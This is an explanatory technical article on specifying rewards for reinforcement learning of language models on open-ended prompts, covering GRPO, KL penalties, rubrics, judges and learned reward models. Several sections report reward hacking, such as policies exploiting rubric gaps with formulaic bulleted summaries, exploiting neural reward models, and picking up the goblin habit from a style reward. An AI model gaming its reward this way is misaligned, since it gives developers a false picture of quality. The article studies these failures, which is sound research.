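# Specifying rewards for open-ended language model training when no answer can be checked

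## How post-training uses a reward

In pre-training, a developer trains a large neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting language model can continue a document, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question well. Post-training turns it into something people can use, and a growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

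For a mathematics problem a program can usually compute the reward. For advice, a story or an explanation no such program exists, and someone has to say beforehand what a good answer is and then find a way to measure it. The problem matters more now because reinforcement learning has grown so much. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares its cost with that of pre-training in GPU-hours, the hours of work that one graphics processor does. For DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, the ratio was about 5%. For Reflection's model Beam, in October 2026, reinforcement learning took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pre-training. (Much of that time goes into writing answers, so the share of arithmetic is smaller.)

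### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers, or rollouts, to each prompt. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ. A reward function assigns each rollout a number, and the optimiser adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make the tokens in higher-scoring rollouts more probable and those in lower-scoring ones less probable. The next step repeats this with the updated policy and new prompts.

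The training run for R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), was typical in size. Each of its 10,400 steps used 32 questions, and the model generated 16 answers to each question, for a total of over five million answers. People cannot read and mark that many, so the reward has to come from an automatic method that takes little compute.

R1-Zero learned by a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which most of the experiments on rubrics also use. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward a prompt should yield, and compare each answer with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

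advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four rollouts for one prompt earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.218.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.35 | +1.61 |

The optimiser makes D more likely, A much less likely, and B and C slightly less likely. In the basic version, every token of an answer has the same advantage, so a good sentence in rollout A becomes less likely along with the rest of the answer. GRPO also caps how much a single update can gain from shifting any one token's probability. With the common cap of 0.2, a token that had probability 0.01 can rise to at most 0.012 in that update.

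The model learns only from differences between rewards within a group, and the rewards' overall level and spread don't matter. B and C earned 0.4 and got negative advantages, whereas the same reward alongside two answers worth 0.1 would have given them positive ones. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.53 would have produced exactly the advantages in the table, although gaps of a hundredth may be only noise in the grader's scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces this to the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions whose rewards barely vary. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore omit this division when they train on writing and advice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without the division, a hard question that only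 a few rollouts get right counts for less, and such questions may be the ones most worth learning from.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. This happens often in mathematics, where a model that has mastered a problem gets every attempt right. *DAPO* (2025) discarded prompts whose rollouts were all right or all wrong and sampled more until the batch was full. Adding this step to the paper's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 42% to 50% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. With open-ended prompts, a sensible criterion can be useless for the same reason. If all sixteen answers are polite, a mark for politeness raises every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels it.

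### The KL penalty

Nothing so far keeps the policy near the language it started with. Many training runs therefore maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of training. The KL divergence takes the answers that the policy now writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference. It is zero while the two models agree. If the policy abandons half of what the reference would have written and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Writing a thousand answers and always keeping the one with the highest score comes to roughly 6.

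The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence. The policy that maximises the formula gives each answer its original probability times exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second at β = 0.4, and about 55 times as likely at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, even if that answer is wrong.

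Values of β are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the scale of the reward and on where the penalty is applied. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which weakens the constraint further. *DAPO* removed the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy trained without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. Removing it is probably easier to defend when the reward is an exact check, because the score contains less error for the policy to exploit.

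It is unclear how much protection the penalty gives. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against a learned score with several values of β and measured true quality separately. Policies at the same divergence had the same quality, regardless of β. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

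### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer against a known result, a test or a proof. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, gave training with such rewards its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It kept the standard objective above but replaced the learned score with a checking function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, plus instructions with constraints that a few lines of code can test.

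Mathematics and programming suit this because whoever sets the problem already knows the answer or can write tests that a correct program must pass. The check takes almost no compute, always gives the same result, and doesn't depend on the solution's style. Most importantly, passing the check is close to the actual goal, so optimising heavily for it does relatively little harm. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards based on comparing final answers with known ones and running code against test cases, plus a reward for correct formatting, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

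Some questions have to be rewritten before a program can check their answers. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number, because formulas were awkward for a program to compare. A problem whose solution had the form (a + √b)/c became one that asked for a + b + c. Even then, a high score on a check doesn't mean the model is better at other tasks. Some of the smaller *Tulu 3* runs reached 89.4% on a set of school word problems but tended to do worse on other measures, and the released model scored 87.6% on the same problems.

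### Three prompts without a check

A parent writes, "My daughter is two, she has had a fever since yesterday and she's hardly drinking. Should I take her in?" A program can't check the reply against a final answer, because the right advice depends on facts the parent hasn't given, such as how high the fever is and whether the child is alert. The training run also has no record of what happened to the child. A good reply asks about the missing facts or explains which signs mean the parent should take her in now. A reply can give the right recommendation and still be bad if it frightens the parent or leaves out the symptom that matters most.

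Suppose someone asks for a short story, under 800 words, about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work. A program can check the word count but little else. Comparing the result with a reference story would be pointless, since two excellent stories need not share a sentence. The prompt lacks a standard of "better" that competent readers would agree on. In *What is RLVR?*, a textbook on verifiable rewards, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" and gives this as a reason for having dictated much of the book himself.

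Checks can catch only some of the faults in a literature overview. Code can confirm that the cited papers exist, and a patient reader can compare each sentence with its source. But neither check will reveal that the overview omits a study that matters, such as a large one that contradicts the rest, or gives a weak experiment as much space as a strong one. Finding those faults would require a complete account of what belongs in the overview and how much weight each part deserves, and producing that account would be most of the work of writing the overview.

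### Judges, rubrics and learned reward models

Training still requires a number for every rollout. A judge, which is a language model that reads the prompt and the answer and returns a grade, can provide it. Without further guidance, the judge gives the whole answer a single score, such as 7 out of 10. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists the known biases of such judges, including favoring long answers and answers that the judging model itself produced.

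A rubric gives the judge a list of written criteria, usually with weights, and often one list per prompt. For the worried parent, "names the signs that call for emergency care" might have a heavy weight and "suggests ways to get the child to drink" a lighter one. The judge assesses the answer against each criterion, and the reward is most commonly the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Wolfe notes that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check.

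A learned reward model is a network trained on many comparisons between pairs of answers to output a single score for a new answer. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 such pairs. Nobody writes the criteria down, so the standard the model applies to a given prompt stays implicit in its parameters. This is Weng and colleagues' main criticism of learned reward models.

### Proxy reward and gold score

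All of these numbers are proxy rewards, which training optimises but which only approximate what people want. To find out whether the answers are improving, researchers need a second measurement that isn't used in training, called the gold score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to score every rollout. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model from another company, which cost twenty times as much, score answers to a separate set of prompts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier models from different companies as their reference. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges throughout.

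None of these is ground truth. In theoretical work, "gold reward" can mean the human preference itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it as a quantity that nobody observes, while training maximises the proxy within a fixed limit on KL divergence. In experiments, the gold reward is always a stand-in that is better and more expensive than the proxy but still has errors. Yang and colleagues therefore don't draw conclusions from the size of the gap between their two judges, since one may simply be stricter. They check whether the two curves diverge during training, which a constant difference in strictness cannot cause.

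Over-optimisation is the stretch of training in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls. In reward hacking, the policy earns proxy reward by exploiting an error or gap in the reward. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. Such hacking is a common cause of over-optimisation, but a researcher can see the proxy reward and gold score diverge without yet knowing which exploit is causing it.

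DeepSeek met the problem while training R1 on general prompts. The policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse as its score from the helpfulness model rose. To limit this, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning.

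## Why success on an open-ended prompt is hard to write down

A proxy reward can be wrong because the grader makes mistakes, but the problem often arises earlier, when someone has to state what the grader should look for.

### Success differs from prompt to prompt

A good reply to the parent of the feverish child probably asks a question, while a good lighthouse story doesn't. An instruction to be "helpful, accurate and clear" applies to both prompts but specifies very little about what a good answer to either would contain. Weng and colleagues call this the prompt-level reward specification problem. For each prompt, someone has to decide which local requirements an answer should satisfy, which qualities need a judgment of the whole answer, and which constraints a program can check exactly.

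Suppose a tenant wants an email to her landlord about broken heating. It should have at most 150 words, mention that she first reported the fault on 3 November, and not sound angry. A hard-constraint checker, a small program that tests an exact requirement, can count the words. "Gives the date of the first report" is a local requirement that a judge can mark separately. A program that searched for "3 November" would wrongly fail an email that said "November 3rd". Whether the email sounds angry depends on all its sentences together. It could give the date, ask for the repair and name a deadline, and still read as a threat.

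Weng and colleagues point out that a judge marking criteria one by one can overlook how the parts of an answer interact, while a single grade for the whole answer can be unreliable on strict constraints. When they added checkers to one judge's overall grade on RewardBench v2, a test of how well graders rank answers, the judge's score on precise instructions rose from 61.8 to 66.4, and its scores in the other categories barely changed. Checkers can't tell whether a claim is true or an argument is sound.

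One system writes the rubric and the checkers from the prompt alone, before the policy has written any answers, and later averages the resulting scores with a global grade. Every rollout for a prompt is therefore judged by the same standard, which matters when training compares rollouts with one another. But prompts leave out a lot of the information needed to write that standard.

### Competent graders disagree

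OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human comparisons of answers, and asked them to infer what each user had wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Professional expertise doesn't obviously raise agreement above the rate for InstructGPT. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The tasks were much harder than InstructGPT's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

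Agreement also depends on which answers people compare. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers judged pairs of summaries, with 50% agreement expected by chance. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a model trained without reinforcement learning, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. All the answers in a group of rollouts come from one policy, so training needs a reward for the kind of pair that people found harder to judge. Agreement rose to about 95% on pairs that the researchers had discussed. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that one of them had missed, although people can also persuade each other during a discussion.

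Graders still disagree when they have a written criterion. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, 186 physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these cases, nearly all with two graders, and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of them. They agreed on the other 77.5%, compared with the roughly 65% expected from two graders who answered at random but marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, as the physicians did.

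Why physicians split is mostly unclear. Differences in their strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information matters more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% when only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was. So they could usually agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, but had more trouble when the user left out a fact, as the worried parent did. Even so, these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

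Many other disagreements reflect differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets of human comparisons. They sorted samples of these pairs by the cause of the disagreement, and a pair could have more than one cause. The table gives the main causes.

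| Cause | Example of a prompt | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | Describe the difference between two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Write a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | Find an algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
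| Technical level | Explain "Schrödinger's cat" | 10% | 10% |

One answer to the necklace question had 356 words and the other had 53. One response playing a database server described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Hiring more graders would make the majority verdict more reliable, but it wouldn't show which length this particular user wanted. A specification that adopts the majority's preference treats a matter of taste as a rule. Using a model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem either, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that model judges' scores track human scores less closely on the answers that people disagree about most.

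### Criteria change once people see answers

For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a tool that suggests criteria for a model's answers and turns them into automatic checks, then watched nine developers use it. In the standard task, a model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Five developers wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any answer with an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

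The developers also all had a criterion against hashtags, but the criterion turned out to mean different things to them. Some answers listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". One developer wanted Nike left out, and another wanted to keep it without the symbol. A third said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging answers, and they doubt that more time would settle them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the study had only nine developers, who each worked for at most 40 minutes. Eight of them also said that the tool's suggestions matched the criteria they wanted, so a first draft based on the prompt can capture much of what people want.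 Later work also derives criteria from answers. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, adds that a numerical scale requires comparisons. Anyone using the scale has to work out what answers with the same score have in common and how they differ from answers with other scores.

People can grade the same work differently without having changed their criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea both times without telling them. The two ratings of that idea had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. On the ten-point scale, a person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before it could confidently be called a real change of view. Yet the average rating didn't shift significantly,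 and the researchers' implicit weights for originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. They seem to have kept their priorities but applied them inconsistently. However, the survey gave them eight fixed qualities to rate, so they couldn't add a ninth, as some of the developers in the tweet study would have done.

Rubrics that a model writes from the prompt can similarly omit criteria that matter. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a "Total" column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. A natural rubric requires the column, correct totals and no changes elsewhere. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both get full marks, although only the formulas will update when the user edits a figure. The missing criterion is easy to overlook until the two attempts are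 compared.

Their system, RubricCraft, looks for such differences between attempts and adds criteria for them. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original workbook. RubricCraft had an advantage in this comparison, because its rubric writer also saw how a reference solution differed from the original workbook. A compromise for training would be to sample some answers, revise the rubric and then leave it unchanged, but the policy keeps changing during training, so later answers can differ in ways that the first samples didn't. Revising rubrics also takes many tokens. RubricCraft used an average of 575,000 per task, which would come to about 7.5 billion for the 13,000 prompts that Weng and colleagues trained on, though short answers should need far fewer tokens than spreadsheets.

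### Rewarding a style also rewards what comes with it

After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

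The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in answers to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which came with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was almost 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

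OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with those words. OpenAI calls this reward a "reward signal" and does not describe how it worked. It was meant to encourage a playful style, and a goblin metaphor is playful. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The fault is visible only across many answers, so a reward that scores each answer separately can't account for the policy making the same joke in thousands of other conversations.

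OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of creatures also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same relative amount. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. Some outputs with the habit were then used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and this could strengthen the habit. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The audit is direct evidence that the reward favoured mentions of creatures. OpenAI inferred how the habit spread from the parallel rise and the contents of the data, and does not report testing this explanation by retraining a model without the reward.

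OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as banning talk of such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a reward for a warm or confident style might also teach a habit that no word search would find, such as playing down doubts.

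### What a usable specification has to do

A specification has to distinguish between the answers that the policy actually writes. Weng and colleagues therefore want criteria that still separate answers that are all broadly acceptable. In the spreadsheet example, every attempt had a correct "Total" column, so the two criteria about that column did not help rank the attempts. Deleting such criteria can still be a mistake. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that every attempt may legitimately satisfy a safety requirement, and the criterion would start to matter if a later policy violated it.

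The criteria also have to fit the prompt. HealthBench has some generic criteria that many questions share and others that apply to only one question. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that model graders agreed with each other far more often on the question-specific ones. But a specific criterion catches an error only if someone thought to write it. Yang and colleagues add that it is hard to keep every criterion in a whole dataset specific, so generic templates end up in training.

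The available judge must be able to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. One attempt at the spreadsheet task restyled a header on another sheet. It isn't clear whether that breaks the rule against modifying other sheets, so the verdict depends on the judge. A judge may also be unable to check a criterion that is clear. For example, a judge with no search tool can't check whether a literature overview is missing studies.

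The criteria also have to keep working while training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritises verifiable criteria, which leaves less room for exploitation, and shows the judge only the context it needs. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can favour worse answers if the rubric leaves out important faults. Testing the criteria on the starting policy's answers may not expose this gap, because that policy may not yet have the habits that training will produce.

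## Learning the reward from human comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they can't write down what a good answer needs. A learned reward model turns these judgments into a reward.

OpenAI established the method for language models with its 2020 work on summaries and with InstructGPT in 2022. Lambert treats InstructGPT's three steps as the standard recipe: train the model to imitate human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, and optimise the policy against that reward model. The last step used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older alternative to GRPO. Developers have since changed where the comparisons come from and what the reward model outputs, but many still turn comparisons into scores the same way.

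### From comparisons to a score

For each prompt, the developer collects two answers and asks a rater which is better. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number instead of a probability for every possible next token. It reads the prompt and one answer and outputs a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

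P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives one reply to the worried parent a score of 2.0 and another a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses the first reply is 0.82. If the rater chooses it, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chooses the second reply, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the scores the other way, about 4.5 times as hard.

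Adding 10 to both scores would not change the result, because the formula uses only their difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the training as logistic regression on differences in reward, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. GRPO can still use these scores because it subtracts the group's mean from each one.

If raters disagree and three out of four choose A over B, the formula's loss is lowest when A's score is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than B's. That gap is the same whether everyone finds A slightly better or a quarter of the raters firmly want something else, such as the shorter answer about necklaces. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) traces the use of a single number to a 1947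 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which applies only to preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Raters' preferences violate most of these axioms because they drift during labelling and depend on context and framing.

### What comparisons can capture

The main attraction of learning from comparisons is that raters don't have to explain their choices. In the Manning edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that reward models allow training on signals that are hard to specify, and calls their ability to compress complex features of the data "a sort of magic". One reward model can also score answers to any prompt, including prompts for which nobody has thought about criteria. Each score takes a single pass through the network, without generating any text. By contrast, a judge that marks ten criteria separately has to run ten times per answer, which adds up over millions of rollouts.

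The best evidence that people have tastes they can't articulate comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and Haupt, 2026). The researchers assembled 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts from seven creative domains, then tried to predict the judgments with programs, sets of written criteria, and models trained directly on the data. The trained models matched human preferences more closely than the written criteria did, and often disagreed with them. The gap was largest in peer review and creative writing, and it widened as more people took part in the judgment. The researchers attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, though some of it may only show that the written criteria weren't good enough. Even if better criteria are possible, a developer training a model now can use only those that people have managed to write.

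### What else the reward model learns

The reward model's criteria are hidden in its parameters, so a developer who notices that it underrates replies asking the parent for missing facts can't find and edit the rule responsible. The usual remedy is to collect more comparisons. The loss also favours any feature that helps predict the raters' choices, whether or not the raters cared about it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information about such a pair would minimise its loss by scoring the list 0.64 higher. That difference would be reasonable if answers with lists also tended to be more thorough. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy could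 raise its reward by turning any answer into a list.

To isolate such effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while leaving the rest mostly unchanged. One jargon rewrite turned a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

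The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from people's more than half the time. They did best on lists, where the choices differed about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, around 50% of the time, while off-the-shelf judges chose them 75–85% of the time. So replacing a reward model with an off-the-shelf judge can make some of these biases worse.

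Fine-tuning the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in their scores on RewardBench, a standard test. Other repairs have done more harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews work in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. It also argues that correcting one bias shifts training pressure towards other misleading features. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct mathematics answers that a model had padded to an average of 477 words. An older reward model rewarded the padding, but some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalised it. Length bias is hard to remove cleanly because extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

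### Better comparisons, and reward models that write

Language models, which are cheaper than human raters, now label much of the public preference data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and tried to get more out of a small amount of human labelling. People labelled some pairs under strict rules, and several language models then labelled more, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for new pairs like the ones its current reward model got wrong. It then filtered the remaining data automatically and trained on 26 million pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

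One of the resulting reward models, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The strongest model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the first model, so more data was not enough by itself.

The most informative experiment compared ways of collecting labels. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had a description of the desired qualities and a guideline written for that pair, and to 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol and could use search engines and language models. In a related test, labels from language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. So the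 most useful comparisons came from people who had something close to a prompt-specific rubric. This makes learned rewards less distinct from written criteria, although the final reward model still doesn't show which criteria it applies.

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks a winner, which shows more of its reasoning. A judge does this too, but developers train a generative reward model to predict preferences. The version in Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. The researchers trained it with GRPO. When it compared several answers, its reward was 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

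The principles help only if they are good. When GPT-4o wrote its own, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons went from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct rankings, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. That filter requires knowing the correct ranking, which nobody has for new answers, so the researchers trained the reward model to write better principles itself. Running this model again produces different principles, and adding up the scores from as many as 32 runs gives a finer and more accurate reward, whereas an ordinary reward model returns the same number every time. But a generative model has to write text for every score, so 32 runs require 32 times as much text.

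It isn't clear how much writing before scoring improves a reward model's judgments of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative texts that were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Ordinary reward models chose the text that professional evaluators preferred 52.7% of the time, barely above chance, while generative ones, which write before scoring, did so 81.8% of the time. But *UniCreative* (2026) reports a much smaller gap on another writing benchmark, where the best ordinary reward models scored about 78% and its own generative one scored 80.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 73.1%. Training data may matter as much as whether the model writes before scoring.

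### How researchers test reward models

A standard test presents answers whose correct ranking is known and counts how often the reward model's scores agree. RM-Bench varies style separately from substance. In its easy setting the better answer also has the more elaborate style, in the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting the worse answer is the more elaborate one. Guessing would score 50%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report these results:

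| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The two older models did worse than chance in the hard setting, so style often outweighed substance in their scores. The newer ones do much better, so strong style bias isn't inevitable in a reward model. The models in the last two rows share training data but have different base models, and they still differ by 16 points in the hard setting.

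*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts about factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green". About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has trained on them.

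The test still contains superficial clues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched it automatically for features that distinguish good answers from bad ones. Length and formatting helped distinguish them in the part about staying on topic, and apologetic refusals did in the part about safety. The search found no such clue in the part about precise instructions. A reward model could therefore get some of its score through the biases that a developer wants to avoid.

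### Does a good test score predict good training?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how the developer uses the model. In best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and found that scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

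They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, starting from an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, while very poor ones produced worse results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built from a different base model than the policy. Training the reward model on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning also hurt results.

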